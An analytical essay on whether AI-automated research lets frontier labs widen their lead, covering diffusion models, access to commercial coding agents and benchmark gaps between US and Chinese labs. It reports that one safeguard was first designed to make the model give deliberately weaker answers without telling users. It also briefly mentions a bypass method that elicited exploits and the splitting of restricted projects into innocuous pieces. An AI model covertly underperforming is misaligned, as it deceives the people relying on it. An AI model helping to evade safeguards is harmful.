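Some of the difference between Sytsma's and Gan's rates is reasonable, because a training method can pass from one lab to another in months, while a whole economy may need years to reorganise around it. Sytsma bases the slower rate on the finding that research loses about 15% of its value each year, which may suit national economies better than frontier labs. Something closer to Gan's rate seems more plausible for rivalry between labs.

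In both models, diffusion also closes a fixed share of the gap, however large the gap gets. Sytsma notes that imitation might speed up when there is more to gain from it, in which case the gap could become very large but wouldn't grow forever. Imitation might also slow down, because a follower can't make full use of methods that need more compute than it has, and a leader that keeps its best AI models in-house leaves less to copy. Theft doesn't fit either model well, because stolen weights can close most of the gap in one day and then contribute nothing for months.

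### Where Gan's 81% comes from

Gan presents the calibration as an illustrative scenario rather than an estimate.

| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's lag | 6 months | Middle of a range the AI Futures Project judged likely (4 to 8 months) |
| Time to catch a halted leader | 12 months | The AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Time from automated coding to the top of the scale | 18 months | An example figure from the AI Futures Project |
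| Compute growth | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Rise in research productivity | Tenfold | Gan's assumption |
| Diffusion rate | 10.6% of the gap a month | Fitted to the lag and the catch-up time |
| Diffusion's share of initial progress | 81% | Follows from the fit |

The catch-up time matters most. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and training on the outputs of American models. Gan's 81% only expresses that belief as a number, so it isn't evidence for it.

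The diffusion share is also sensitive to small changes in the lag and the catch-up time. Gan's simpler constant-speed formula gives a share of 80% for a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. With a four-month lag the share is 94%, and with an eight-month lag it is 58%. If the lag is six months but catching up takes only eight months, the share drops to about 45%. By contrast, doubling the length of the takeoff to 36 months barely changes the share in the full model, which becomes 82%.

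Compute data offer a rough check on Gan's calibration, which gives the follower 13% of the leader's research capacity, as much as it would have with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Epoch AI estimates that China has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. Under Gan's assumption about returns to compute, this would give China about 37% of the leader's research capacity. A follower with that capacity would need diffusion for only about half of its progress to stay six months behind. If the leader halted, the follower could catch up in about eight months.

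This is a reason to suspect that 81% is too high, but not a strong one, because no single lab uses all of a country's chips, many chips serve customers rather than research, and Chinese labs may get less research out of each chip.

### What could measure diffusion

Benchmark results show that followers tend to catch up where they are furthest behind. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares how 12 developers improved from one model release to the next in different categories of tasks. For every 10 points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next release improved by 4.8 points more on average. The relationship remained after controlling for overall model strength and was strongest among the weaker models.

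If a developer releases a model every six months, closing 48% of a gap per release is about 10% a month, almost exactly Gan's rate. If it releases one every three months, it closes about 20% a month. The match with Gan's rate is not strong support for that rate, because a developer can improve in a weak category without imitating others. It may put more of its own effort there, and if its last model scored badly by chance, the next will tend to score better. The relationship is therefore useful evidence that developers catch up, but weak evidence that diffusion is the reason.

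To distinguish what followers discover themselves from what they learn from the leader, researchers would need to check whether followers slow down when the leader's knowledge becomes harder to get. This could happen when a lab stops publishing its methods, blocks rivals from training on its models' outputs, or delays a release. Researchers could also trace the methods in followers' models to whoever first developed them, and compare followers' progress with the compute they spend on their own experiments. Some knowledge also spreads through the commercial tools that leaders sell. Researchers would need to treat these tools separately because followers can use them to do their own research.

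A pause by the leader would be especially informative, because an imitator should slow down as it gets closer but an independent follower should not. The predicted effects are large enough to detect even with poor data. If all diffusion stopped, Gan's follower would immediately lose 81% of its speed. A follower with 37% of the leader's research capacity would lose about half, and a fully independent one would lose nothing.

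## Can followers automate their research with the leaders' commercial tools?

The leading labs sell AI agents much like the ones that speed up their own research. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and anyone with a subscription can use it too. OpenAI sells a similar agent called Codex. If followers can buy the agents a leader uses for research, they can get much of the leader's speedup. That would weaken the third claim behind lead amplification, which is that followers don't get the same speedup in time.

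The argument is most convincing for routine research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a hypothetical lab with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for improvements to existing methods and 200 explore new ones. The 800 mostly design, code and run experiments and write up the results, and agents already do a lot of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that AI was speeding up the company's engineering much more than its research judgement. A commercial coding agent can give the same kind of help to anyone with a codebase and a problem to work on.

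### Who already uses them

Even followers with strong models use a rival's agents. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) cites reports that engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude to Google's own tools, and that several threatened to leave if they had to switch. In an informal survey, fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Google's Gemini for coding, although the audience may have leaned towards Anthropic. In August 2025, Wired reported Anthropic's claim that OpenAI's technical staff were using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5.

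Smaller Western developers also depend on these tools. When Anthropic restricted Fable 5's help with AI development, Nathan Lambert, who had recently led work on open models at the research institute AI2, was one of the angriest critics. He objected to losing access to cutting-edge models "for my work" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

The evidence about China is less direct. Second Thoughts notes that Chinese companies often use American models, and that Chinese labs appear to train partly on those models' outputs (distillation), another way to benefit from a rival's product. Chinese researchers are also interested in automating AI research. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes a roadmap by 35 of them, some from ByteDance. The roadmap has five levels, from AI that carries out upgrades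 designed by people to AI that redesigns the improvement process itself. The researchers placed about three-quarters of 491 existing papers on the two lowest levels and 6% on the highest. This classification shows what researchers are studying, but not how much any Chinese lab has automated.

None of these accounts includes a progress multiplier for a follower, so the best available approach is to assess the quality of the tools a follower can get.

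### What older tools cost a follower

Suppose the leader's multiplier doubles every year, and a follower has the same compute and equally good staff but uses tools d months older than the leader's internal ones. The leader's multiplier is then 2^(d/12) times the follower's. The table starts from a multiplier of 2.4 for the leader, the figure derived earlier from METR's main estimate for Anthropic.

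| Follower's tools | Ratio of the two multipliers | Follower's multiplier now | Leader's extra progress over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month old | 1.06 | 2.3 | 0.2 years |
| 3 months old | 1.19 | 2.0 | 0.6 years |
| 9 months old | 1.68 | 1.4 | 1.4 years |
| No AI | 2.4, rising to 4.8 | 1 | 2.5 years |

The last column measures software progress in years at the pace of a lab without AI. The leader makes about 3.5 years of progress by this measure over the next 12 months. A one-month delay reduces the follower's progress only slightly, while a nine-month delay reduces it by about 40%.

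If a ban stops the follower from buying the leader's tools, d becomes the age of the best tools it can still get. If those are eight months behind, the ratio is 1.59. If the follower can only keep the tools it already has, those tools fall further behind every month, and the ratio doubles in a year. A follower that starts with three-month-old tools would go from a ratio of 1.19 to 2.38.

Most followers can also build agents on their own models, so a leader gains less by refusing to sell its tools. A lab six months behind has models about as good as the leader's were six months ago, so its own agents give a ratio of 1.41. Buying three-month-old tools from the leader would reduce that to 1.19, but eight-month-old tools would be worse than the lab's own. Commercial access therefore matters most to labs that are far behind, and only if the leader sells its tools fairly soon after it starts using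 them.

Equal tools alone wouldn't close the gap. If AI tools always sped up both labs' research by the same factor, the leader would stay the same number of years ahead, measured in research at human pace. The lag in calendar time would shrink, though, because the follower would cover that distance faster as its tools improved.

These estimates depend on how quickly the leader's multiplier grows. If it doubled every six months instead of every year, three-month-old tools would give a ratio of 1.41 and nine-month-old tools a ratio of 2.83.

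### Delays and models held back

In 2026 the delay was about three months for at least one important generation of models. Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview in March, when the company polled them about it. The public first got a model of that class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. In between, as Second Thoughts pointed out, only Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos for general work, since outside partners had it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic held the model back because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, but the delay still gave its researchers a head start.

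Since June, Anthropic has released its best models in two versions that share the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, while the public got Fable 5, which has extra safeguards. When the safeguards detect a restricted request, they usually pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In more than 95% of Fable sessions, no requests were passed on, according to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, so customers were getting the full model for most ordinary coding. Anthropic kept the same arrangement in September for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to their *System Card* (2026).

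Government testing could lengthen the delay. Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to let the US government test models before broad release if they advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Customers have to wait for those tests to finish, but a lab's own researchers may not have to.

A hidden delay is worse for followers than an announced one. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each race or slow down. When rivals see a firm's progress only after it deploys an AI model, a longer lag lets the firm build a larger lead before anyone responds. The paper doesn't model the sale of research tools, but the same logic applies, because a follower that doesn't know about a better agent can't rush to build its own or hire more people to make up for it.

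### Restrictions on building rival models

Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and OpenAI has a similar rule about using its models' outputs. Wired reported in 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, though Anthropic said it would still allow benchmarking and safety tests. Google DeepMind's continued use of Claude suggests that enforcement is selective, or that large partners negotiate their own terms. Google also sells Claude through its cloud service, which gives Anthropic good reason to maintain the relationship.

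With Fable 5, Anthropic began to enforce the rule through the model itself. One set of its classifiers, small AI systems that screen requests, flags work on frontier language models. Anthropic's examples are pretraining software, systems for training across many chips, and AI chip design. When a request is flagged in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Developers who use Fable through its programming interface get a refusal by default, but can choose to have another model answer.

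In the original version of this safeguard, Fable would have given deliberately weaker answers without telling the user, for instance by modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These percentages are small because few organisations build frontier models, but the affected requests could be a large part of what those organisations want the tool for.

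Researchers objected strongly, and within two days of the release Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, agreed that the secrecy was a serious mistake but defended the restriction itself, arguing that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to stop others from building frontier models with Fable, even if some of those reasons are competitive. Anthropic says it imposed the restriction to avoid accelerating developers whose safeguards may be worse than its own. The restriction has the same effect on the lead whichever motive matters more.

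Anthropic's test of speeding up a small model's training code gives a rough idea of how much a follower loses when Opus 4.8 answers instead of Mythos 5. On average, Mythos 5 made the code about 70 times as fast and Opus 4.8 about 33 times. The test probably understates Opus 4.8's ability, because the model tended to stop after one round of improvements. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, reached 51 times. All three results are far beyond what a skilled person achieves in a day, so a follower that has to use the weaker model still gets a lot of help.

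The restriction also covers only part of AI research. Anthropic says the restriction narrowly targets frontier development and should not affect most AI research. Cleaning data, analysing results and building evaluations may often look like ordinary programming. A rival could also divide a forbidden project into harmless-looking pieces, although this would take time and still break the terms of service.

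### Bans by country and ownership

Labs also refuse some customers altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries, so a Chinese lab can't get around the rule by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore.

Chinese companies still use American models despite these bans. But a lab that has to go through resellers or disguised accounts can lose its access at any time, and running thousands of agents on its main codebase that way would be a considerable risk. The bans are probably better at preventing this heavy, routine use than at stopping individual researchers from getting help.

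The main alternative is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They have no usage limits, no foreign owner can switch them off, and a lab can train them further on its own code. Many of the best come from Chinese labs. Second Thoughts estimates that Chinese models lag by about eight months in practice, somewhat more than their benchmark scores suggest. That lag corresponds to the ratio of 1.59 in the example. A Chinese lab's compute shortage would then limit how many agents it could run.

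### Price and usage limits

A large lab could afford to use the leaders' commercial tools heavily. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*. If a follower with 200 researchers bought each of them $600 of AI a day, roughly matching OpenAI's median researcher, it would spend about $30 million over 250 working days. At $7,000 a day, which OpenAI's heaviest users exceeded, it would spend $350 million. Both sums are less than the billions it costs to develop a frontier model, but a university group or a small start-up could afford neither.

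Prices for a given level of capability also fall quickly. Fable 5.1 came out less than three months after Fable 5 and matched or beat it on agentic coding benchmarks at about half the cost per task. But the price drops mostly apply to older capabilities. Second Thoughts argues that access to the newest ones has become more expensive, and that the period when almost everyone could use the best AI is ending.

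Usage limits may be harder to get around, because chips are scarce and the leader decides who gets them. When Fable 5 returned in July after a short withdrawal, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for one week, and after that they had to buy credits. Second Thoughts also describes frequent outages at Anthropic. At least three times, attempts to free up computing capacity accidentally made Claude Code worse, once for over a month. If the shortage gets worse, a lab can cut what it sells before it cuts what its own researchers use.

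### Secrecy and know-how

A follower that uses the leader's agents has to send its code to a competitor. This became more sensitive with Fable 5, because Anthropic started keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Even if nobody at Anthropic reads a rival's training code, the rival has to trust the company's promises and security. Anthropic also estimated how many organisations its AI-development safeguard would affect, which suggests that it can see roughly who is doing AI development.

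The risk that the leader will steal secrets through its tools should worry close competitors most, because a lab that is a month behind is more likely than one that is a year behind to have methods the leader lacks. But close competitors can also avoid the risk more easily, because they have good agents of their own to use for their most sensitive work.

The tools also don't include the leader's codebase or its record of what has worked. In one of Anthropic's examples of typical internal use, an interpretability researcher wanted to change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. Claude read the company's existing code for this, built new tools and ran the test in an existing experiment system. A follower could use Claude in much the same way, but Claude would have to start from what the follower had already built. It also wouldn't have a record of the leader's failed experiments,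 so it might repeat them.

Good researchers would still matter to a follower that buys agents. Hyperdimensional argues that models rarely come up with great research ideas, but that an expert with many automated assistants could test far more ideas. If so, buying agents helps a follower with strong researchers much more than one that hopes to replace researchers with agents.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

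Access to commercial models can end suddenly, as it did in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported. Its other models stayed available.

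The government was worried about a method Amazon researchers had found for getting around Fable's safeguards. They had used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that much weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. It trained a new classifier that blocked the method in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

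The direct effect on a follower was probably tiny. If losing Fable set a follower back to tools three months older, the formula implies that it worked about 16% more slowly for 19 days and so lost three days. The withdrawal changed even less for work on frontier models, because Fable already passed many of those requests to Opus 4.8. The order also affected the leader, since Anthropic's foreign employees lost the right to use its best models.

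The longer-term risk is more serious. The order took effect immediately, applied by nationality and gave no detailed reason. A foreign lab that had built its research around Fable would have had no time to prepare and no way to know how long the ban would last. American followers were safer but still exposed, because many of their researchers are foreign nationals.

On the day that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI also confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system in practice. The administration reportedly finished its framework for such releases in early August but did not publish it, according to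 the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Followers therefore can't tell in advance which models they will be able to buy, or when.

A sensible follower would respond by keeping a second supplier and maintaining agents based on its own or open-weight models. Its worst case would then be the ratio for those older tools, rather than the much larger ratio for a lab with no AI. But maintaining the backup takes staff time and compute, and the leader doesn't need one.

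### What the leader gains from selling

Selling agents also helps the leader, because the revenue pays for compute. Second Thoughts describes coding agents as an enormous source of income and the tool that is speeding up AI research. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic were pulling ahead of most competitors before AI made much difference to research, because success brought them customers, investment and talented staff. Rival labs' purchases are a negligible part of that revenue. Even $350 million a year is only about 1% of what SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 cost to build. Most of the money comes from the far more numerous customers who will never build a competing model.

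A leader that wants to deny its tools to rivals can exclude them individually through terms of service, classifiers and bans, which costs little revenue but lets some rivals through. Or it can stop selling its best model to anyone, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027, which works much better but gives up the income. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a firm earns no profit from new capability until it deploys it. But when chips are as scarce as they were in 2026, withholding a model clearly benefits the leader by freeing chips to run experiments or more AI researchers. Those chips become more valuable inside the lab as the multiplier rises, so leaders will probably be most tempted to stop selling when followers most need the tools.

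## Did the gaps between labs grow from 2024 to 2026?

If lead amplification has already begun, the leader's advantage should have grown since AI took on a substantial share of the research. According to METR's figures, Anthropic's pace increased in about October 2025. So 2024 and most of 2025 are the baseline, and the year since then is the first period in which amplification can be tested.

| | If leads are being amplified | If diffusion keeps up |
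|---|---|---|
| Time one lab stays ahead | Longer | Unchanged or shorter |
| Changes of leader | Rarer | As common as before |
| Followers' calendar lag | Grows, unless they get the same speedup a little later | Stable or shrinking |
| Capability gap | Grows | Stable or shrinking |

The capability gap between labs can widen even if the time lag between them stays the same, so the lag alone can't show whether the gaps grew. Most of the evidence on both measures comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier types of model.

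### How long leaders stayed ahead

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

Even if no lab had caught up with another, each model would have held the lead for less time, because labs now replace their own models so often. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the frontier labs released a model every 213 days on average in the years before reasoning models. Since late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have released one every 51 days. The length of time a lab stayed on top, whichever of its models held the record, is therefore a more informative measure.

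Since GPT-4, OpenAI's three longest stays at the top of Epoch AI's scores began in September 2024, April 2025 and December 2025, and lasted 6.6, 7.1 and 5.9 months. The lead passed between labs four times each in 2024 and 2025, and three times in 2026 up to 9 November. Neither measure suggests that leads became more secure as AI took over more of the research.

| Date | Leading lab | Runner-up | Gap in points |
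|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | OpenAI (126.2) | Anthropic (121.1) | 5.1 |
| 30 June 2024 | Anthropic (130.0) | OpenAI (128.8) | 1.2 |
| 31 December 2024 | OpenAI (142.7) | Google (135.2) | 7.5 |
| 30 June 2025 | OpenAI (147.5) | Google (145.8) | 1.7 |
| 31 December 2025 | OpenAI (155.1) | Google (153.1) | 2.0 |
| 30 June 2026 | Anthropic (162.5) | OpenAI (161.7) | 0.8 |

The largest gap in the table dates from the end of 2024, before AI was doing much research. That October, Kahn (2024) had reported in *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* that several rivals matched GPT-4o, although an early version of o1 still gave OpenAI an edge in reasoning. The full version of o1 then gave OpenAI a lead of more than seven points, and Google closed most of it within six months.

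The smallest gap, Claude Fable 5's 0.8-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro, is too small to be meaningful. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points.

A bigger lead appeared on 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI scored it at 174, against 169 for the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point lead is about four months of progress. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days, and the two were together at the top of the index when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them on Epoch AI's own office tasks.

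OpenAI can't have copied Fable 5.2 in that time, so it must already have had a model of about the same quality nearly ready. The tie is therefore evidence that the two labs were progressing in parallel, not that knowledge spread quickly between them. The size of the lead was also uncertain. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) had earlier put GPT-6 Astra at 166, which differs from the model's later score by more than half of Fable 5.2's lead.

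Which lab leads also depends on the subject. Lee's analysis put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (late November 2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of economically valuable work but judged it bad at software engineering. Coding matters more than most subjects for automating research, so OpenAI's overall scores may overstate its standing in the skills needed to amplify a lead.

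The changes were mixed for developers below the top two. The next table shows how far each developer's best model was behind the best score on 13 August of each year.

| Developer | Points behind, 2025 | Points behind, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 5.6 | 0 |
| Google | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| xAI (later SpaceXAI) | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Meta | 17.0 | 7.3 |
| Best Chinese developer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

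Anthropic went from almost six points behind to the lead in ten months, and Meta more than halved its gap. If the 2025 leader had been pulling away from everyone, all of these gaps should have grown. The changes in the rest of the table are only one to three points. They could reflect amplification, since OpenAI and Anthropic have the best coding agents and both gained on Google and xAI. But Google has since released the first Gemini 4 models, which Kan and colleagues considered an impressive improvement.

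### Chinese and open-weight followers

Every model that has topped the index since 2023 came from the United States. Over that period, the best Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also calculated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points, in October 2025. For January to May 2026, the lag was four months and 8 points, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described as a slight widening.

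Epoch AI's scores also show how the lag changed over time. The table below gives the average lag in each period. Each day's lag is the number of months since an American model first reached the best score that any Chinese model had reached by that day. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is calculated the same way.

| Period | Best Chinese model: lag | Gap in points | Best open-weight model: lag | Gap in points |
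|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 12.6 months | 7.9 | 12.6 months | 6.7 |
| July–December 2024 | 9.9 months | 6.9 | 4.9 months | 5.6 |
| January–June 2025 | 3.8 months | 5.3 | 3.8 months | 5.3 |
| July–December 2025 | 6.0 months | 5.6 | 6.0 months | 5.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 6.6 months | 8.9 | 6.7 months | 9.5 |
| 1 July–13 August 2026 | 5.5 months | 6.5 | 5.8 months | 7.0 |

The Chinese and open-weight results have been nearly identical since the end of 2024 because the best open-weight models have nearly all been Chinese. Most of the difference in late 2024 is due to Meta's Llama 3.1.

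Between early 2024 and early 2026, the time by which Chinese labs trailed American labs fell by almost half, while the capability gap grew slightly. In early 2024 the frontier had barely moved since GPT-4, so being 8 points behind meant being a year behind. Two years later American labs were gaining 9 points in about seven months, so the shorter lag doesn't mean that Chinese labs had caught up in capability.

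The rise from early 2025 to early 2026 looks more like amplification. The lag grew by almost three months and the gap by 3.6 points, just as AI began to do much more of the research. But early 2025 was an unusually good time for followers, because the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 only five weeks after o1. And in July 2026 another Chinese lab, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which reversed a good part of that rise. The lag averaged 5.4 months from 1 July to 13 August 2025 and 5.5 months over the same dates in 2026, while the gap rose from 4.7 points to 6.5.

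In November, Fable 5.2 scored about 17 points higher than Kimi K3. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because it is between a new American model and a Chinese one that was almost four months old, and Chinese labs had released newer models by the end of the month.

### Why published lags disagree

Another popular index, the Intelligence Index, shows the opposite trend. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates it from about ten benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the index to calculate how much earlier a closed model had reached each record-setting open model's score. The next table compares three of these lags with the lags from Epoch AI's scores, counted in the same way on the day of release.

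| Open-weight model | Lag on the Intelligence Index | Lag on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 9.8 months | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |

Since 2024, open models have almost caught up on the Intelligence Index but have fallen further behind on Epoch AI's index. Both comparisons use the same dates and method, so the disagreement must come from the scores. For example, GLM-5.2 equals OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index but is more than four points behind it on Epoch AI's.

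The Intelligence Index consists of benchmarks that are hard for today's models. Models from 2023 and 2024 fail most of them, so their ranking is unreliable, as yaroslavvb acknowledges, and this may partly explain the 9.8-month lag. Recent scores can mislead for a different reason, which is that labs can train models on tasks that closely resemble well-known public benchmarks. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues selected, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

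On tests of narrower skills, open models tend to lag by more than the four months that Epoch AI reported in May. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6–7 months in cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly. Labs probably have less reason to train for a furniture test, so the longer lag there fits the suspicion that tuning for popular benchmarks makes trailing labs look closer than they are. But two skills are too few to establish that.

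The method of calculating the lag can matter as much as the choice of tests. Models rarely have exactly equal scores, and scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to handle this. The first uses the date of the leader's next model above the follower's score, which makes the lag too short. The second uses the next model below, which makes it too long. The third fits a smooth line to the leader's scores. For DeepSeek-R1, Epoch AI's scores give a lag of 1.1 months by the first method, 4.3 by the second and 2.2 by the third. The six-period table above uses the first method. A smooth line would lengthen its lags since 2025 by up to about a month but leave the same pattern.

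Cloutier and colleagues instead measure how long open models take to match the first important closed model of each era. They date the reasoning era from OpenAI's o1-preview, which DeepSeek matched after 8.5 months, and the era of AI agents from Claude Opus 4.5, which Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 surpassed after 4.8 months. In their data, this time has halved with each new era. This suggests that followers are learning new techniques faster, but it doesn't measure how far behind they are, because the closed labs keep releasing better models. Kimi K2.6 was still 7.6 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index on the day it came out. The halving also depends on which model is chosen to mark the start of an era. GPT-5.2 was already better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it.

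Some of the smallest reported gaps are percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. A percentage like this can't be converted into months, because it depends on where the scale starts. On Epoch AI's scale, the best Chinese model was only 4.9% behind in early April 2026, but that gap represented more than six months of progress.

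Extrapolating any of these trends is risky. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a straight line through the lags on one benchmark and projected that open models would catch up around 3 December 2026. That date has passed, and open models are still behind. The post treated the date as a joke, however, and went on to repeat the analysis on 18 benchmarks.

### Would a growing lead have been visible?

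Suppose software normally provides half of all AI progress, and the progress multiplier is 1.5 for the leader and 1.3 for its followers. The leader's overall pace is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5, or 1.25 times normal, and the followers' is 1.15 times normal. Each year, the lead grows by 0.1 years (1.2 months) of normal progress, or 1.4 points on Epoch AI's index.

The margin of error on a single score is larger than that. Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about three points either way, or nearly three months of progress. Averaging over many models reduces the error, but the average gap between the best American and Chinese models still varied from one period to the next with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

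That variation lets us estimate the data's statistical power, the chance that they would reveal an effect of a given size. The table assumes two years of half-yearly averages and a conventional test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Leader's and follower's multipliers | Growth of the lead per year | In points | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.3 | 1.2 months | 1.4 | 30% |
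| 2.4 and 2.0 | 2.4 months | 2.8 | 72% |
| 2.4 and 1.4 | 6 months | 7 | over 99% |

The multiplier of 2.4 is the estimate for Anthropic based on METR's figures. The followers' multipliers match the earlier examples: 2.0 for a lab using tools three months older than the leader's, and 1.4 for one using tools nine months older. With multipliers of 1.5 and 1.3, it would take about three and a half years of data to have a good chance of noticing that the lead was growing.

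These chances are too optimistic, because they assume that the multipliers differed for the full two years. Developers have probably had multipliers above 2 for a year at most. Successive averages also aren't independent, since one strong model can keep a developer's score high for months.

A straight line fitted to all six American–Chinese gaps since 2024 is flat. If the line starts in early 2025 instead, it shows the gap widening by about 1.8 points a year, with a standard error of about 1.4. That is compatible with no amplification and with either of the two weaker cases in the table, but it is hard to reconcile with the strongest case, because 7 points a year is almost four standard errors away. So if AI is amplifying the American lead over China at all, it is probably doing so slowly.

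The near-tie between OpenAI and Anthropic is even less useful as evidence that amplification is weak. Both labs have good agents and use them heavily, so their multipliers may be almost equal. If so, we wouldn't expect a lead between them to grow. The near-tie does count against the idea that a lab with a slight lead soon leaves all its rivals behind.

None of this rules out a much stronger effect later. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 25 in August 2027 and DeepCent has one of 10. By the same arithmetic, OpenBrain's lead would be growing by seven and a half years of normal progress each year. That growth would be obvious without a statistical test, but the scores from 2024 to 2026 could look the same whether or not it was coming.

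An early sign might be faster progress at the frontier while the lag in months stays the same. A six-month lag means a gap of 7 points if the leader gains 14 points a year, and 14 points if it gains 28. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, predicted a score of about 168 for early November, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range. One high score isn't much evidence of an acceleration, especially since Epoch AI had revised at least one other recent score upwards, but several more like it would be.

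### What public scores leave out

Growth in compute could produce or conceal a change as large as the one that weak amplification predicts. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points. If a leader's compute grows fourfold a year and a follower's grows threefold, the gap widens by almost two points a year even without automated research. This matters most for the comparison with China, where the shortage of chips alone could explain the widening in early 2026. Faster compute growth at a follower could also hide a real difference in multipliers.

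Public scores also leave out models that labs use only internally. Cloutier and colleagues consider the possibility that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public got Fable 5. If Mythos was as good as Fable 5 by then, Anthropic was about six points ahead of the best public model at the time, although the index showed OpenAI in the lead. OpenAI may also have had an internal model better than its public one, so the gap between the two labs is unknown.

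Hidden models are an old problem, however. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, so measuring leads from the end of training rather than from release would lengthen the oldest lead on record more than the recent ones. Delays can also be short. In early November, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a quantum conjecture from 2008. Fable 5.2 came out two days later and may well have been the same model.

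Delaying releases distorts the comparison only if leaders and followers wait for different lengths of time. If the leader holds its models back three months longer than a follower, the gap between their release dates understates the leader's real lead by three months. Deliberate delays by American labs could therefore make amplification harder to detect when it was starting to matter.

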